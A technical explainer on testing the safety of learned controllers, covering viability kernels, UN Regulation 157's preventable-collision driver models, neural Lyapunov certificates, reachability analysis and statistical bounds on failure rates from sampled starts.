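The largest value is zero, at a = 8, so V no longer changes and full braking is the best action. At 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m, V is 3.75 m, so the best controller stops with 3.75 m to spare. With a gap of 50 m, V is −6.25 m, so the car would have needed another 6.25 m of road.

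Few systems have such a formula, so the computer usually has to store V at the points of a grid. With 100 points per variable, the braking car needs 10,000 points and the shuttle, with its four variables, needs 100 million. A system with six variables needs 10¹² points, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. A drone has twelve variables if the state includes its position, its orientation and how fast both are changing, so its grid would need 10²⁴ points. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables, since each one multiplies it by 100. Wang and Zhang used 331,240 grid points for a car described only by its position and heading.

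### How UN Regulation 157 separates preventable collisions

Regulators also have to decide which collisions a system should have prevented. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h. Under the regulation, a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

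The regulation, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), counts a collision as preventable if a simulated competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. This guidance applies to three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower car, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

UNECE offers two driver models. In a cut-in, the simulated driver in performance model 1 starts to notice the other car when its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver needs 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 s to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 s. The driver in performance model 2 has a reaction time of 0.75 s and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent.

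A separate paragraph gives a formula for cut-ins. If the other car keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in m/s. Multiplying by v gives a gap of v²/12 + 0.35v, which is the distance a car needs if it waits 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s².

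At a closing speed of 20 m/s, these rules give the following gaps:

| Rule | Delay | Deceleration | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability kernel of the braking car | none | 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| Learned controller of the braking car | none | 6 m/s² | 33 m |
| UNECE formula for cut-ins | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² | 40 m |
| UNECE performance model 1 | 1.15 s | rises to 7.6 m/s² in 0.6 s | 55 m |

The last two rows are not directly comparable. Model 1's gap applies when the other car leaves the middle of its lane, but the formula's gap applies later, when that car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking.

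From gaps between 25 m and 40 m, immediate full braking would prevent a collision, but the formula doesn't require the system to prevent it. If the learned controller reacted within 0.35 s, it would satisfy the formula at every closing speed, even though it crashes from gaps between 25 m and 33 m. UNECE acknowledges this difference and expects automated systems to be able to prevent some collisions that it classes as unpreventable.

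The kernel contains the starts from which some controller can stay safe, but the regulation is based on whether one imagined driver can. That driver's safe starts all lie inside the kernel only if the real road has at least as much grip as the model assumes. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car closing at 20 m/s needs 50 m to avoid a collision, but the formula has no term for friction and still requires the system to avoid one from 41 m. Another paragraph of the regulation requires systems to adapt their speed to bad weather, which should make such cases rarer.

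*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers. It used 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. In each near-crash, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event without the driver's reaction and let each model brake instead. Model 1 generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three of the 38 events. Model 2 generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements.

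A human driver avoided the collision in all 38 cases, so every start was viable, barring errors in the reconstructions. Model 1 would still classify three of the collisions as unpreventable. The sample can't show how often people fail in such situations, because it contains only near-crashes and excludes distracted drivers.

How a tester describes a cut-in also affects its classification. De Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways and simulated each with ten following distances. They ran four driver models on the recorded movements, then on simplified versions with only a few parameters. One simplification, similar to UNECE's, assumes that the car cutting in keeps a constant speed. Simplifying the movements changed which runs failed, and the size of the effect depended on the driver model and the pass criterion. If the car brakes after cutting in,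 a description that omits this leaves out part of what determines whether a collision is avoidable.

### Whether to keep doomed starts in the test

The simplest policy is to remove starts from which every controller would crash. In the test with speeds of 20 to 30 m/s and gaps under 50 m, 78% of runs end in a collision whatever the controller does. Those runs take up test time and make a good controller look almost as bad as a poor one. It is also unreasonable to blame a manufacturer for collisions that no controller could avoid.

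However, some unavoidable collisions are worse than others. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, which covers the models in Regulation 157, describes unpreventable scenarios as those in which the automated system can only reduce the severity of the accident. From 30 m/s with a gap of 50 m, the learned controller hits the obstacle at 17 m/s, while full braking would have slowed the car to 10 m/s at impact. The faster impact has about three times the energy. A test that removes this start or only counts collisions does not measure that difference.

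A controller may also have caused the doomed state. The label applies to the moment the run begins, and the car may have reached that state by driving too fast for the conditions. The shuttle, for example, already brakes as hard as the tyres allow on every road slippery enough for it to crash within its operating region, so all its collisions come from doomed starts. Removing these starts would give the shuttle a failure rate of zero, even though it would still hit people on wet roads. If the runs began several seconds earlier, while the shuttle could still slow down, some of those collisions would count as avoidable.

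It is therefore better to keep the doomed starts but score them separately. For viable starts, the tester reports how often the controller fails. For doomed starts, the tester reports how much worse the outcome was than the best one possible, such as a collision at 17 m/s when 10 m/s was achievable. The operator also needs the overall failure rate, because passengers are exposed to collisions from both kinds of start. If too many starts in the operating region are doomed, the operator has to change the region or lower the speed limit, since retraining can't make those starts safe.

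In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) simulated a runner as a weight on a springy leg. Its state is a single number, the share of its energy stored in height at the top of each hop. The controller chooses the angle at which the leg lands, between 0° and 30°. Heim and Spröwitz simulated a fine grid of heights and angles and found that the runner can keep going from any state of at least 0.675. From lower states it falls, either immediately or after a few lower and lower hops.

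The controller received a reward for every hop. A poor initial controller might fall immediately from almost every viable height, leaving it with no reward and no indication of how to improve. From some heights that were not viable, the same leg angles gave at least one more hop, which was enough to learn from. When Heim and Spröwitz included these starts, the set of controller settings from which learning could begin grew by 79%. Nearly doubling the random variation in the leg angle enlarged that set by only 13%. When they trained from 50 random initial controllers, the wider set of starts produced 60% more successes than viable starts alone.

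This doesn't settle how to choose starts for a test. A start from which no controller could stay safe is useful in training if the controller learns something from it, but it is useful in a test only if the outcome reveals something about safety. Heim and Spröwitz switched to viable starts once a controller averaged more than three hops, because they wanted a runner that stayed up from those starts. They worked only in simulation, with one state variable, and acknowledge that a real robot may break when it falls.

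### Learning the kernel from data

When a system has too many variables for a grid, researchers can train a neural network to estimate the kernel. Wang and Zhang's method imitates the grid procedure but uses recorded runs instead of known equations of motion. In each pass, a network learns which recorded states led, without a violation, to a state that the previous pass kept.

They tested it on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer around a circular obstacle. The training data had 200,000 recorded transitions. They compared the result with a Hamilton–Jacobi grid solution at 60,000 states, alongside two earlier methods, FVI and FISOR. FVI requires the equations of motion, while FISOR used the same recordings as their own method.

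| Method | Doomed states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

These results are good, but they come from a system small enough to solve on a grid. Wang and Zhang also tried their method on 17 larger tasks, where they measured how well the resulting controllers behaved rather than how accurate the estimated kernels were. The error rates also depend on where they sampled, since half of the 60,000 states came from a ring around the obstacle.

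Recorded data can also make the kernel look too small. The method recognises a viable state only if the recorded behaviour took a safe action there often enough. If the method wrongly rejects a viable state, it never adds that state back, and it may also reject states that lead there. Wang and Zhang therefore keep any state from which a recorded run stayed safe for enough steps. In a system without randomness, such a run proves that the state is viable for that many steps.

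Eisele and colleagues use data to train a model of how the system moves and to estimate where the model's predictions are unreliable. A second network then learns to override actions that could lead to failure or into an unreliable area. As the robot collects more data, the reliable area grows. On a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated walker, this reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established methods. They acknowledge that the safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. The set of states they treat as safe also leaves out states where the model's predictions are too unreliable, so a tester shouldn't assume that failure is unavoidable from every state outside it.

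An estimate that suits a safety filter may be a poor choice for a test. A filter that overrides dangerous actions must not accept doomed states, so FISOR's 0.00% for wrongly accepting them is attractive, and its 5.52% for wrongly rejecting viable states only makes the system more cautious. For a tester who removes every state the estimate rejects, the wrong rejections are the greater problem. The braking car's avoidable collisions make up 7.7% of its viable starts and all lie next to the edge of the kernel. An estimate that wrongly rejected 5.52% of the viable starts, all along that edge, would hide about 72% of these collisions.

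Even a simple error in the physics matters. This table shows how the braking car's 25% collision rate divides if the tester assumes the wrong maximum deceleration:

| Assumed maximum deceleration | Apparently unavoidable | Apparently avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 25% | 0% |
| 7 m/s² | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| 8 m/s² (true value) | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| 9 m/s² | 16.7% | 8.3% |

A tester who assumes 7 m/s² misses 43% of the avoidable collisions, and one who assumes 6 m/s² misses all of them. A tester who assumes 9 m/s² blames the controller for collisions it couldn't have prevented.

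The tester can limit this problem by sorting starts into viable, doomed and undecided. If the simulator is accurate, one controller that brings the system to a safe stop is enough to prove that a start is viable. That controller can be a slow planning program with access to the full state, even if it would be impractical in a real car. Failing to find such a controller doesn't prove that the start is doomed, because a better one may exist. To prove that, the tester needs a calculation showing that the system would fail even with every assumption in its favor, such as brakes stronger than any real car has. If the tester knows only that the braking car's maximum deceleration is between 7 and 9 m/s², 4.8% of all starts remain undecided, and the avoidable collision rate lies between 3.6% and 8.3%.

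## Finding the starts from which this controller stays safe

Engineers can calculate the braking car's safe starts with simple algebra, but they have to estimate the safe starts for a large neural network. They can prove that a region is safe, but the region they can prove is usually smaller than the full safe region. They can also simulate runs from many starts, which can trace the full region more closely but may miss failures between the sampled starts.

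### Settling at the target and avoiding failure

Control engineers have mostly studied the region of attraction, the states from which a given controller eventually brings the system to an intended equilibrium, such as a pendulum standing upright. But a tester usually needs the controller's safe set, the states from which the system never enters the failure set. The two can differ because a run may enter the failure set before reaching the equilibrium, or avoid failure without ever settling there.

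Xu and Tran (2025) found both cases in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two neural networks to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart that had to stay within 0.2 m of the middle of its track, one using a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and the other using a simplified linear model. When they simulated the second network on the detailed model, the pendulum settled upright, but the cart passed the 0.2 m limit first, so that start is in the region of attraction but not in the safe set. On the real equipment, the same network twice held the pendulum up for more than 40 s while the cart shook back and forth. If only a fall or a cart leaving the track counts as failure, those runs were safe while they lasted, but they didn't converge.

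The safe domain of attraction contains only the starts that meet both requirements. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, define it for a system that moves in steps. If X is the set of allowed states and the equilibrium is at zero, the domain is

$$D = \{\,x_0 \in X : x_k \in X \text{ for every } k \text{, and } x_k \to 0\,\}$$

Every start in D provably has a ball of other successful starts around it if the next state depends continuously on the current one, X excludes its own boundary, and the system recovers exponentially fast from small disturbances near the equilibrium. A tester can therefore expect starts very close to a successful one to succeed too, but the proof doesn't give the size of the ball.

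In *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains*, Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu (2026) study the domain of stabilisation, a counterpart to the viability kernel that contains every state from which some sequence of allowed actions leads to the target. They point out that a particular controller's domain of attraction may be strictly smaller, especially when the actuators have limits.

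### Lyapunov's condition

Most proofs about these regions use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If ẋ = f(x) describes how the state moves with the controller switched on, then V changes along a run at the rate V̇ = ∇V(x)·f(x), and it decreases wherever this rate is negative.

A level set contains all states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. A closed and bounded level set lies inside the region of attraction if V̇ is negative everywhere in it except at the equilibrium (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025, *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*). A run that starts in the set can't leave it, because V would have to increase. The level set is therefore a certified inner estimate, meaning that every state in it belongs to the region, although the region may contain many more.

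Take the system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x². Then

$$\dot V = 2x(-x + x^3) = -2x^2(1 - x^2)$$

This is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1, so every level set with c below 1 qualifies, and together they cover |x| < 1. The estimate is exact here. From x = 0.9 the state falls to about 0.1 within 3 s, but from x = 1.1 it grows without limit in less than 0.9 s.

Now suppose that states with x ≥ 0.6 are forbidden. The safe domain of attraction is everything between −1 and 0.6. A run from x = −0.9, for example, rises towards zero and never becomes positive. But the level sets of x² are symmetric, so excluding 0.6 also excludes −0.6. This V therefore certifies only |x| < 0.6, which is three quarters of the true domain.

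In two dimensions the choice of V matters much more. Add a second variable that moves according to ẏ = −y + y³/16. The two variables don't affect each other, so the true region of attraction is the rectangle with |x| < 1 and |y| < 4. All four functions in this table satisfy Lyapunov's condition, but they certify very different shares of the rectangle:

| V | Shape of the certified region | Share of the true region |
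|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | Circle of radius 1 | 20% |
| x² + (y/4)² | Ellipse | 79% |
| x⁴ + (y/4)⁴ | Rounded rectangle | 93% |
| x²⁰ + (y/4)²⁰ | Nearly a rectangle | 99.6% |

The circle's radius can't exceed 1 because V̇ is zero at x = 1, y = 0. This also keeps the circle from growing in the y direction, where there is plenty of room. A tester who sees only the circle might conclude that the controller fails from 80% of the rectangle, although every start in the rectangle is safe.

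To show that a state is safe, we need V̇ to be negative on the whole level set through it, not just at the state itself. For example, V = x² + y² is falling at x = 1.1, y = 2, because y shrinks faster than x grows. But V̇ isn't negative everywhere on the level set through that point, and x still runs off to infinity.

### Training a network to be the Lyapunov function

An engineer can derive a quadratic V from the equations of motion near the equilibrium, and its level sets are ellipses. Ellipses often fit the true region badly, so researchers have used neural networks, which can represent more complicated shapes.

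One function the network could learn comes from the mathematician V. I. Zubov. It uses a penalty that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Under suitable conditions, the total penalty 𝒱(x) along the run from x is finite if the run converges and infinite if it doesn't. The function W(x) = 1 − e^(−𝒱(x)) converts this total to a number between 0 and 1, and the region of attraction is the set where W is below 1. For ẋ = −x + x³ with a penalty of 2x², the total is −ln(1 − x²), so W is x², which is why x² gave the exact answer earlier.

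Serry and colleagues multiply the penalty by a factor that becomes infinite at the boundary of the forbidden states, so W is below 1 exactly on the safe domain of attraction. They train a network to approximate W, partly on simulated runs, and set the target to 1 when a run enters a forbidden state or diverges. They also penalise the network when its values at successive states violate the equation that W satisfies.

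A good fit at the training points proves nothing about the states between them. Researchers therefore often combine training with a program that checks the whole domain:

1. Train the network on a sample of states.
2. Have the verifier search the domain for a state where Lyapunov's condition fails.
3. If it finds one (a counterexample), add that state to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that there is none inside the current level set, raise c and check again, until the largest level set that passes is found.

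The verifier may be a general solver such as dReal, which checks whether any real numbers satisfy a formula, up to a small numerical tolerance. It may also be a tool built for neural networks, such as α,β-CROWN, which bounds a network's output over a box of inputs and splits the box when the bounds are too loose.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use a variant without step 3. They train a network with 512 hidden neurons on a 50 by 50 grid of states and reward it for the number of grid points that its level set certifies. dReal then checks a small square around each of those points. If a square contains a counterexample, they drop that point and every point with a higher V instead of retraining. This avoids an open-ended cycle, but the region can only shrink after training. Near the equilibrium, V and V̇ are both tiny and the solver may report false counterexamples because of its tolerance, so they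 leave out a small ball around the equilibrium and prove by algebra that V decreases inside it.

They tried this on two systems with two variables each. One was the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard test case whose region of attraction is bounded by a closed curve. The verified region nearly filled the area inside that curve and was larger than the regions from two quadratic functions, one of which they had optimised for size. They plot the regions but give no areas.

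Serry and colleagues build their certified region in three stages. Algebra near the equilibrium gives a small ellipse, and a verifier then enlarges it as far as the condition holds. The neural network extends the region further, and its values need to be right only outside a core that the ellipse already covers. Between that core and the outer boundary, W must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step, so each run reaches the core after a limited number of steps.

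This table lists their three systems. The growth figures follow from the levels, because an ellipse's area is proportional to c and a four-dimensional ellipsoid's volume to c². The times are for verifying the neural function.

| System | Variables | First ellipse, c | Enlarged ellipse, c | Growth | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, one obstacle | 2 | 1.78 | 11.14 | 6 times | 402 s | 358 s |
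| Two-machine power system, two obstacles | 2 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4 times | 3,491 s | 295 s |
| Two-generator power system, no obstacles | 4 | 1.34 | 140.6 | 11,000 times | Unfinished after 7 days | Verified |

The published coefficients give the enlarged ellipse an area of 2.8 in the Van der Pol system and 0.11 in the two-machine system. They also show that both ellipses stopped growing because they touched an obstacle. Since each ellipse is symmetric about the equilibrium, the obstacle limits it on the opposite side too, as in the example with x ≥ 0.6 forbidden. The neural regions are larger because they can bend around the obstacle. In the four-variable system, a tester who stopped at the first ellipsoid would have certified less than a ten-thousandth of the volume that the same quadratic function could cover.

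The systems in these two papers use a neural network only as the Lyapunov function. Their controllers are not learned, and their equations of motion are short formulas. If a neural network also chooses the actions, the verifier has to bound both networks together. The results show that the method works for two to four variables, but they are not evidence that it would work for a car that drives from camera images.

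### Systems with random disturbances

With random disturbances, two runs from the same start can end differently, so each start has a probability of converging. In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) define the p-region of attraction as the set of starts where this probability is at least p.

The condition on V changes only slightly. V may now rise by chance, but its expected rate of change has to be negative throughout the level set V < c, except at the equilibrium. For a run from x₀ in that set, they prove that

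$$P(\text{the run stays in the set and converges}) \ge 1 - \frac{V(x_0)}{c}$$

V cannot be negative and falls on average, so a run that starts where V is a tenth of c has at least a 90% chance of never reaching c. This guaranteed chance drops to 50% for a start where V is half of c, and to zero where V equals c.

Su and colleagues tested this on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator with noise. They verified an ellipse at c = 2.3, with an area of about 4.4, but only a tenth of that area has a guaranteed convergence probability of 90% or more. A neural function gave a larger verified region than both the ellipse and a polynomial found by an established optimisation method. The set they aim to capture contains every start with any positive probability of converging. It would include a start that fails in 99% of runs, so a tester needs the probabilities as well as the outline.

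They assume that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. That may suit a disturbance that grows with the system's motion, but gusty wind pushes a drone even when it is hovering at its target position. They also suggest that noise can sometimes make a run converge when it would otherwise diverge. While comparing their region with that of the noiseless system, they simulated 10,000 runs from one start, and more than 10% converged.

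### Bounding every run from a set of starts

A Lyapunov proof produces a region whose shape depends on V. A tester may prefer to choose the starts first and then check whether they are all safe. For the braking car, the starts might have speeds of 14 to 15 m/s and gaps of 20 to 21 m.

Reachability tools answer this by following the whole set of starts at once. The tool bounds the actions the controller could choose anywhere in the set. It uses these bounds to compute a set containing every state the system could reach by the next control step, and repeats both steps until the time limit. If none of the sets, including those for the moments between control steps, overlaps the failure set, every start is safe for that period. In the braking example, the worst start is 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m, from which the car stops with 1.25 m to spare. A tool can prove all the starts safe if it overestimates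 the distance travelled by less than 1.25 m.

The overestimates are the main difficulty. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45° at each step and the tool stores every set as an upright square. The smallest upright square that contains a rotated one has sides √2 times as long, so the stored square grows by that factor at each step. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the tool's square has sides 16 times as long as at the start. That square may overlap the failure set even though no run goes near that set.

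Similar errors arise inside the controller. If two neurons pass on the same input value, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. A tool that bounds each neuron separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Better tools track how the neurons depend on the same inputs, or split the starts into smaller boxes. But halving each variable's range gives 16 boxes with four variables and 4,096 with twelve.

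The ARCH competition, an annual comparison of verification tools, has a category for systems with neural-network controllers. Each problem specifies the start states, the time limit and the property to prove. A proof holds only for those start states and that period, so the width of the start ranges matters as much as the number of problems solved.

A reachability proof can cover an unlimited period if every state the system could be in at the time limit lies in a certified level set free of forbidden states, because the Lyapunov proof covers everything afterwards. Engineers can also enlarge a certified region by repeatedly adding the states that lead into it. Serry and colleagues note that this converges to the exact region of attraction, but the description of the set gets more complicated with every round.

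### Estimating the region by simulation

Simulation needs no Lyapunov function and works with any controller the tester can run. The simplest method is to draw starts uniformly from the operating region, run the controller from each, and record whether it succeeds or fails. This estimates the share of successful starts, with a statistical error that the tester can calculate, but uses most of the runs on starts whose outcome was predictable.

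If only the boundary matters, the tester can search for it. At 30 m/s the braking car needs a gap of 75 m. A tester who doesn't know this can start with the range from 0 to 100 m, run the car from the middle, keep the half that must contain the boundary and repeat. Seven runs locate the boundary to within 0.8 m, whereas evenly spaced starts would take over a hundred. With more variables, the boundary becomes a surface. An active-learning program then fits a statistical model to the results so far and runs the controller from the start whose outcome is least certain. Both methods can miss an isolated pocket of failures because they concentrate on the boundary they have already found.

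Xu and Tran tried to map the region for their pendulum, whose state is the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. They drew 5,000 starts uniformly, with the cart within 0.2 m of the centre, the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright, and cart speeds of up to 10 m/s and angular speeds of up to 10 radians per second in either direction. A run succeeded if the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the centre for 40 s and the pendulum stayed within 0.05 radians of upright for the last second.

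They judged 5,000 starts too few for such a large region. They then sampled around the starts that had succeeded, in neighbourhoods of increasing size, until they had 80,979:

| Network trained on | Model used for the runs | Stable starts | Share of 80,979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 26,583 | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 16,318 | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 46,178 | 57% |

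These percentages are not success rates over the original ranges, because the method sampled later starts near earlier successes. It is also unclear whether the total includes starts from which all three combinations failed. The method probably favoured whichever combination had the largest region, since more successes meant more neighbourhoods to sample. Many of the failures may have been unavoidable, because a cart that passes the centre at 10 m/s leaves the permitted range in about 0.02 s, or two control steps.

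The first 5,000 starts also gave almost no information about how the networks perform in the conditions in which they had learned. Training runs began with all four variables between −0.08 and 0.08, about a hundred-thousandth of the volume that Xu and Tran later sampled. The chance that even one of the 5,000 starts fell in that range was about 5%. Their final map has a hole near the equilibrium, where they assume that the controllers succeed because they succeeded from the surrounding starts. That is plausible for a pendulum, but a tester should check by running some starts there.

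The map agreed with the laboratory results. The network trained on the linear model, which had the smallest region on the detailed model, failed to keep the pendulum balanced or ran off the track in three of five runs on the real equipment. The other network kept the pendulum balanced even when someone's taps moved it by up to about 14°. Both networks had stabilised the pendulum in ordinary simulated runs, although the one trained on the detailed model did so much faster. However, five runs are few, and the networks may have differed in other ways that mattered, such as their sensitivity to friction in the cart.

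### Learning the region on a real machine

All the methods so far depend on equations or a simulator, either of which may be wrong. A tester could instead run the real machine from many starts, but the runs that best reveal the boundary of the safe region are also the most likely to break the machine. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to map the region by experiment without leaving it.

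The engineer supplies an approximate model, a controller, a Lyapunov function V and a small set of starts already known to be safe. A Gaussian process estimates the difference between the model and the real machine, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The program then finds the largest level set in which V would fall even in the worst case within the estimate's uncertainty bounds. Next it takes a measurement at the state in that set where the estimate is most uncertain, updates the estimate and looks for a larger level set. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ, every level set it finds lies inside the true region of attraction.

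The program can check only finitely many states, so it works on a grid and adds a safety margin for the states in between. It requires V̇ to be below −Lτ at each grid point, where τ is the grid spacing and L limits how fast V̇ can change from one state to another. For ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x², L is 4 between −1 and 1. Even with perfect knowledge of the system, the margin has a large effect:

| Grid spacing | Condition holds up to about | Centre that needs a separate proof |
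|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | \|x\| below 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | \|x\| below 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | \|x\| below 0.53 |
| 0.125 or more | Nowhere | Everything |

The centre always fails the stricter test because V̇ approaches zero there, which is one reason the method needs an initial safe set. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 needs about 200 points here, but a system with four variables would need 1.6 billion.

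Berkenkamp and colleagues tried the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it from more than 30°. Their approximate model left out friction and made the pendulum a third lighter than it was. The safe region this model predicted was too large and included unsafe states. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true one, with a gap between them because of the grid margin.

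The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to check on a real machine. The difference between model and machine must be smooth in a precise mathematical sense and have a known limit on its complexity, and the engineer needs a way to bring the machine to each chosen state without leaving the safe region. The experiment also used a fixed confidence range of two standard deviations instead of the wider, growing range that the theorem uses under its general assumptions.

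A year later, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, let the controller change as well. After each update of the model, their program looks for the controller that gives the largest certified level set and collects more data inside that set. They used it to improve a neural-network controller for a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The certified region applies to only one controller, so an engineer who retrains the network has to compute the region again, even if the new version performs better on average.

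### What each method proves

The methods differ most in what they assume about the system:

| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | Why the region may be too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Lyapunov function | Every start in the level set stays there and converges | The equations are exact | V has the wrong shape, or the verifier runs out of time |
| Lyapunov function with noise | A minimum probability of converging for each start | The equations and the noise model are exact, and the noise vanishes at the equilibrium | The guarantee falls to zero at the edge |
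| Reachability from a set of starts | No start in the set fails before the time limit | The equations, with any stated error limits, are correct | Overestimates build up with every step |
| Simulated starts | Only the outcomes of the runs themselves | The simulator is accurate | It can also be too large, if failures lie between the samples |
| Learning on the real machine | The level set lies in the true region with probability at least 1 − δ | The model's error is smooth and limited, and a first safe set is known | V is fixed, and the grid and the uncertainty both need margins |

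A start outside the certified region may still be safe, so the tester can't count it as a failure. The most useful simulated runs start outside that region but inside the viability kernel, where the proof doesn't establish whether the controller stays safe. Inside the certified region, a simulation based on the same equations can only confirm the proof. Real runs are still worth doing there because a failure would show that the equations are wrong, as they were for the pendulum whose model left out friction.

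## Estimating a failure rate from sampled starts

If a tester draws start states at random and simulates a run from each, the tester can estimate the failure rate, with a margin of error, across all the starts that could have been drawn, including untested ones. The estimate holds only for the distribution that supplied the starts. A run from one start does not prove whether the controller would fail from a neighboring start.

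Suppose that engineers retrain the braking car's network and it now slows the car at 7.9 m/s² instead of 6. Full braking at 8 m/s² needs a gap of v²/16, which is the viability boundary, and the new controller needs v²/15.8. It therefore fails only in the sliver between the two curves, which is 71 cm wide at 30 m/s and narrower at lower speeds. The sliver has an area of 7.1 and the viable starts have an area of 2,437.5, so the controller fails on 0.29% of viable starts. (The rates for this car leave out the doomed starts.)

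### Which starts to draw

To estimate how often passengers will experience a failure, a tester should sample start states in proportion to how often they will occur in service. This requires data about future use, which may be wrong or may not exist yet.

Testing starts drawn uniformly from the region estimates what share of the region is unsafe. This method needs no data on how the controller will be used, but the result depends on which variables the tester draws uniformly. For speeds up to 30 m/s, drawing speed uniformly puts a third of the starts above 20 m/s, while drawing kinetic energy uniformly puts 56% of them there.

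The tester can also divide the region into parts, called strata, and run a fixed number of tests in each. This gives a separate rate for every part, even one that is rare in service. Here are the rates for the retrained car in three speed bands, with an invented pattern of town use:

| Speed at the start | Share of viable area | Share of starts in service | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 m/s | 40% | 80% | 0.03% |
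| 10 to 20 m/s | 35% | 15% | 0.22% |
| 20 to 30 m/s | 25% | 5% | 0.83% |

If starts are spread evenly within each band, the failure rate is 0.10% in expected use and 0.29% over the region. A tester who runs equal numbers in each band and pools the results gets 0.36%. Two manufacturers could publish 0.10% and 0.36% for the same controller, so readers can't compare such figures without knowing where the starts came from. The stratified test is the most flexible of the three, because the tester can multiply each band's rate by its share under any pattern of use. If the operator later moves the cars to faster roads, the tester can calculate a new rate from the old runs, but not from a single pooled rate.

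The differences can be much larger with real neural networks. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated car 10,000 times on each of several versions of a navigation task. One controller exceeded its safety limit in 19.5% of runs on the usual layouts, 90.9% on mildly altered ones and 68.3% on heavily altered ones. A tester could not have predicted the other two rates from the first, or that the mild changes would put more runs over the limit than the heavy ones.

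Some testers fix a list of starts instead. For a test of three learned controllers, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) defines the start distribution as uniform over 256 reset seeds chosen before the evaluation. A simulator generates its starting layouts from these seeds. Fixing the list makes the test easy for others to repeat, but the results apply only to those 256 layouts.

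Some designs spread starts more evenly than random sampling does. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) mentions Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each variable's range into equal slices and places one start in each slice, and Sobol sequences, which keep filling the largest gaps. These designs often estimate an average more accurately than random draws, but their starts are not independent, so the standard binomial bound doesn't strictly apply.

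### What a test without failures proves

If a controller fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 runs, so a tester who sees no failures in 299 runs can claim a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Claiming a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 3/n.

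The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, at most one such test in 20 will find no failures. It doesn't mean that this controller has a 95% chance of being safe.

When some runs fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k failures in n runs, the upper limit is the rate p at which seeing k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly β, where β is 5% for 95% confidence:

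$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\beta$$

To support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a test needs 473 runs if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 after a single failure will pass a controller with a 1% failure rate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Simpler formulas can be too optimistic when failures are rare. The usual normal approximation gives an upper limit of zero after any test without failures, however short. The Wilson interval, a common improvement, gives an upper limit of 0.90% after 299 runs without failures, but a controller with that failure rate would get through 299 runs without failing about 6.8% of the time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson for this reason, although its intervals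 are wider.

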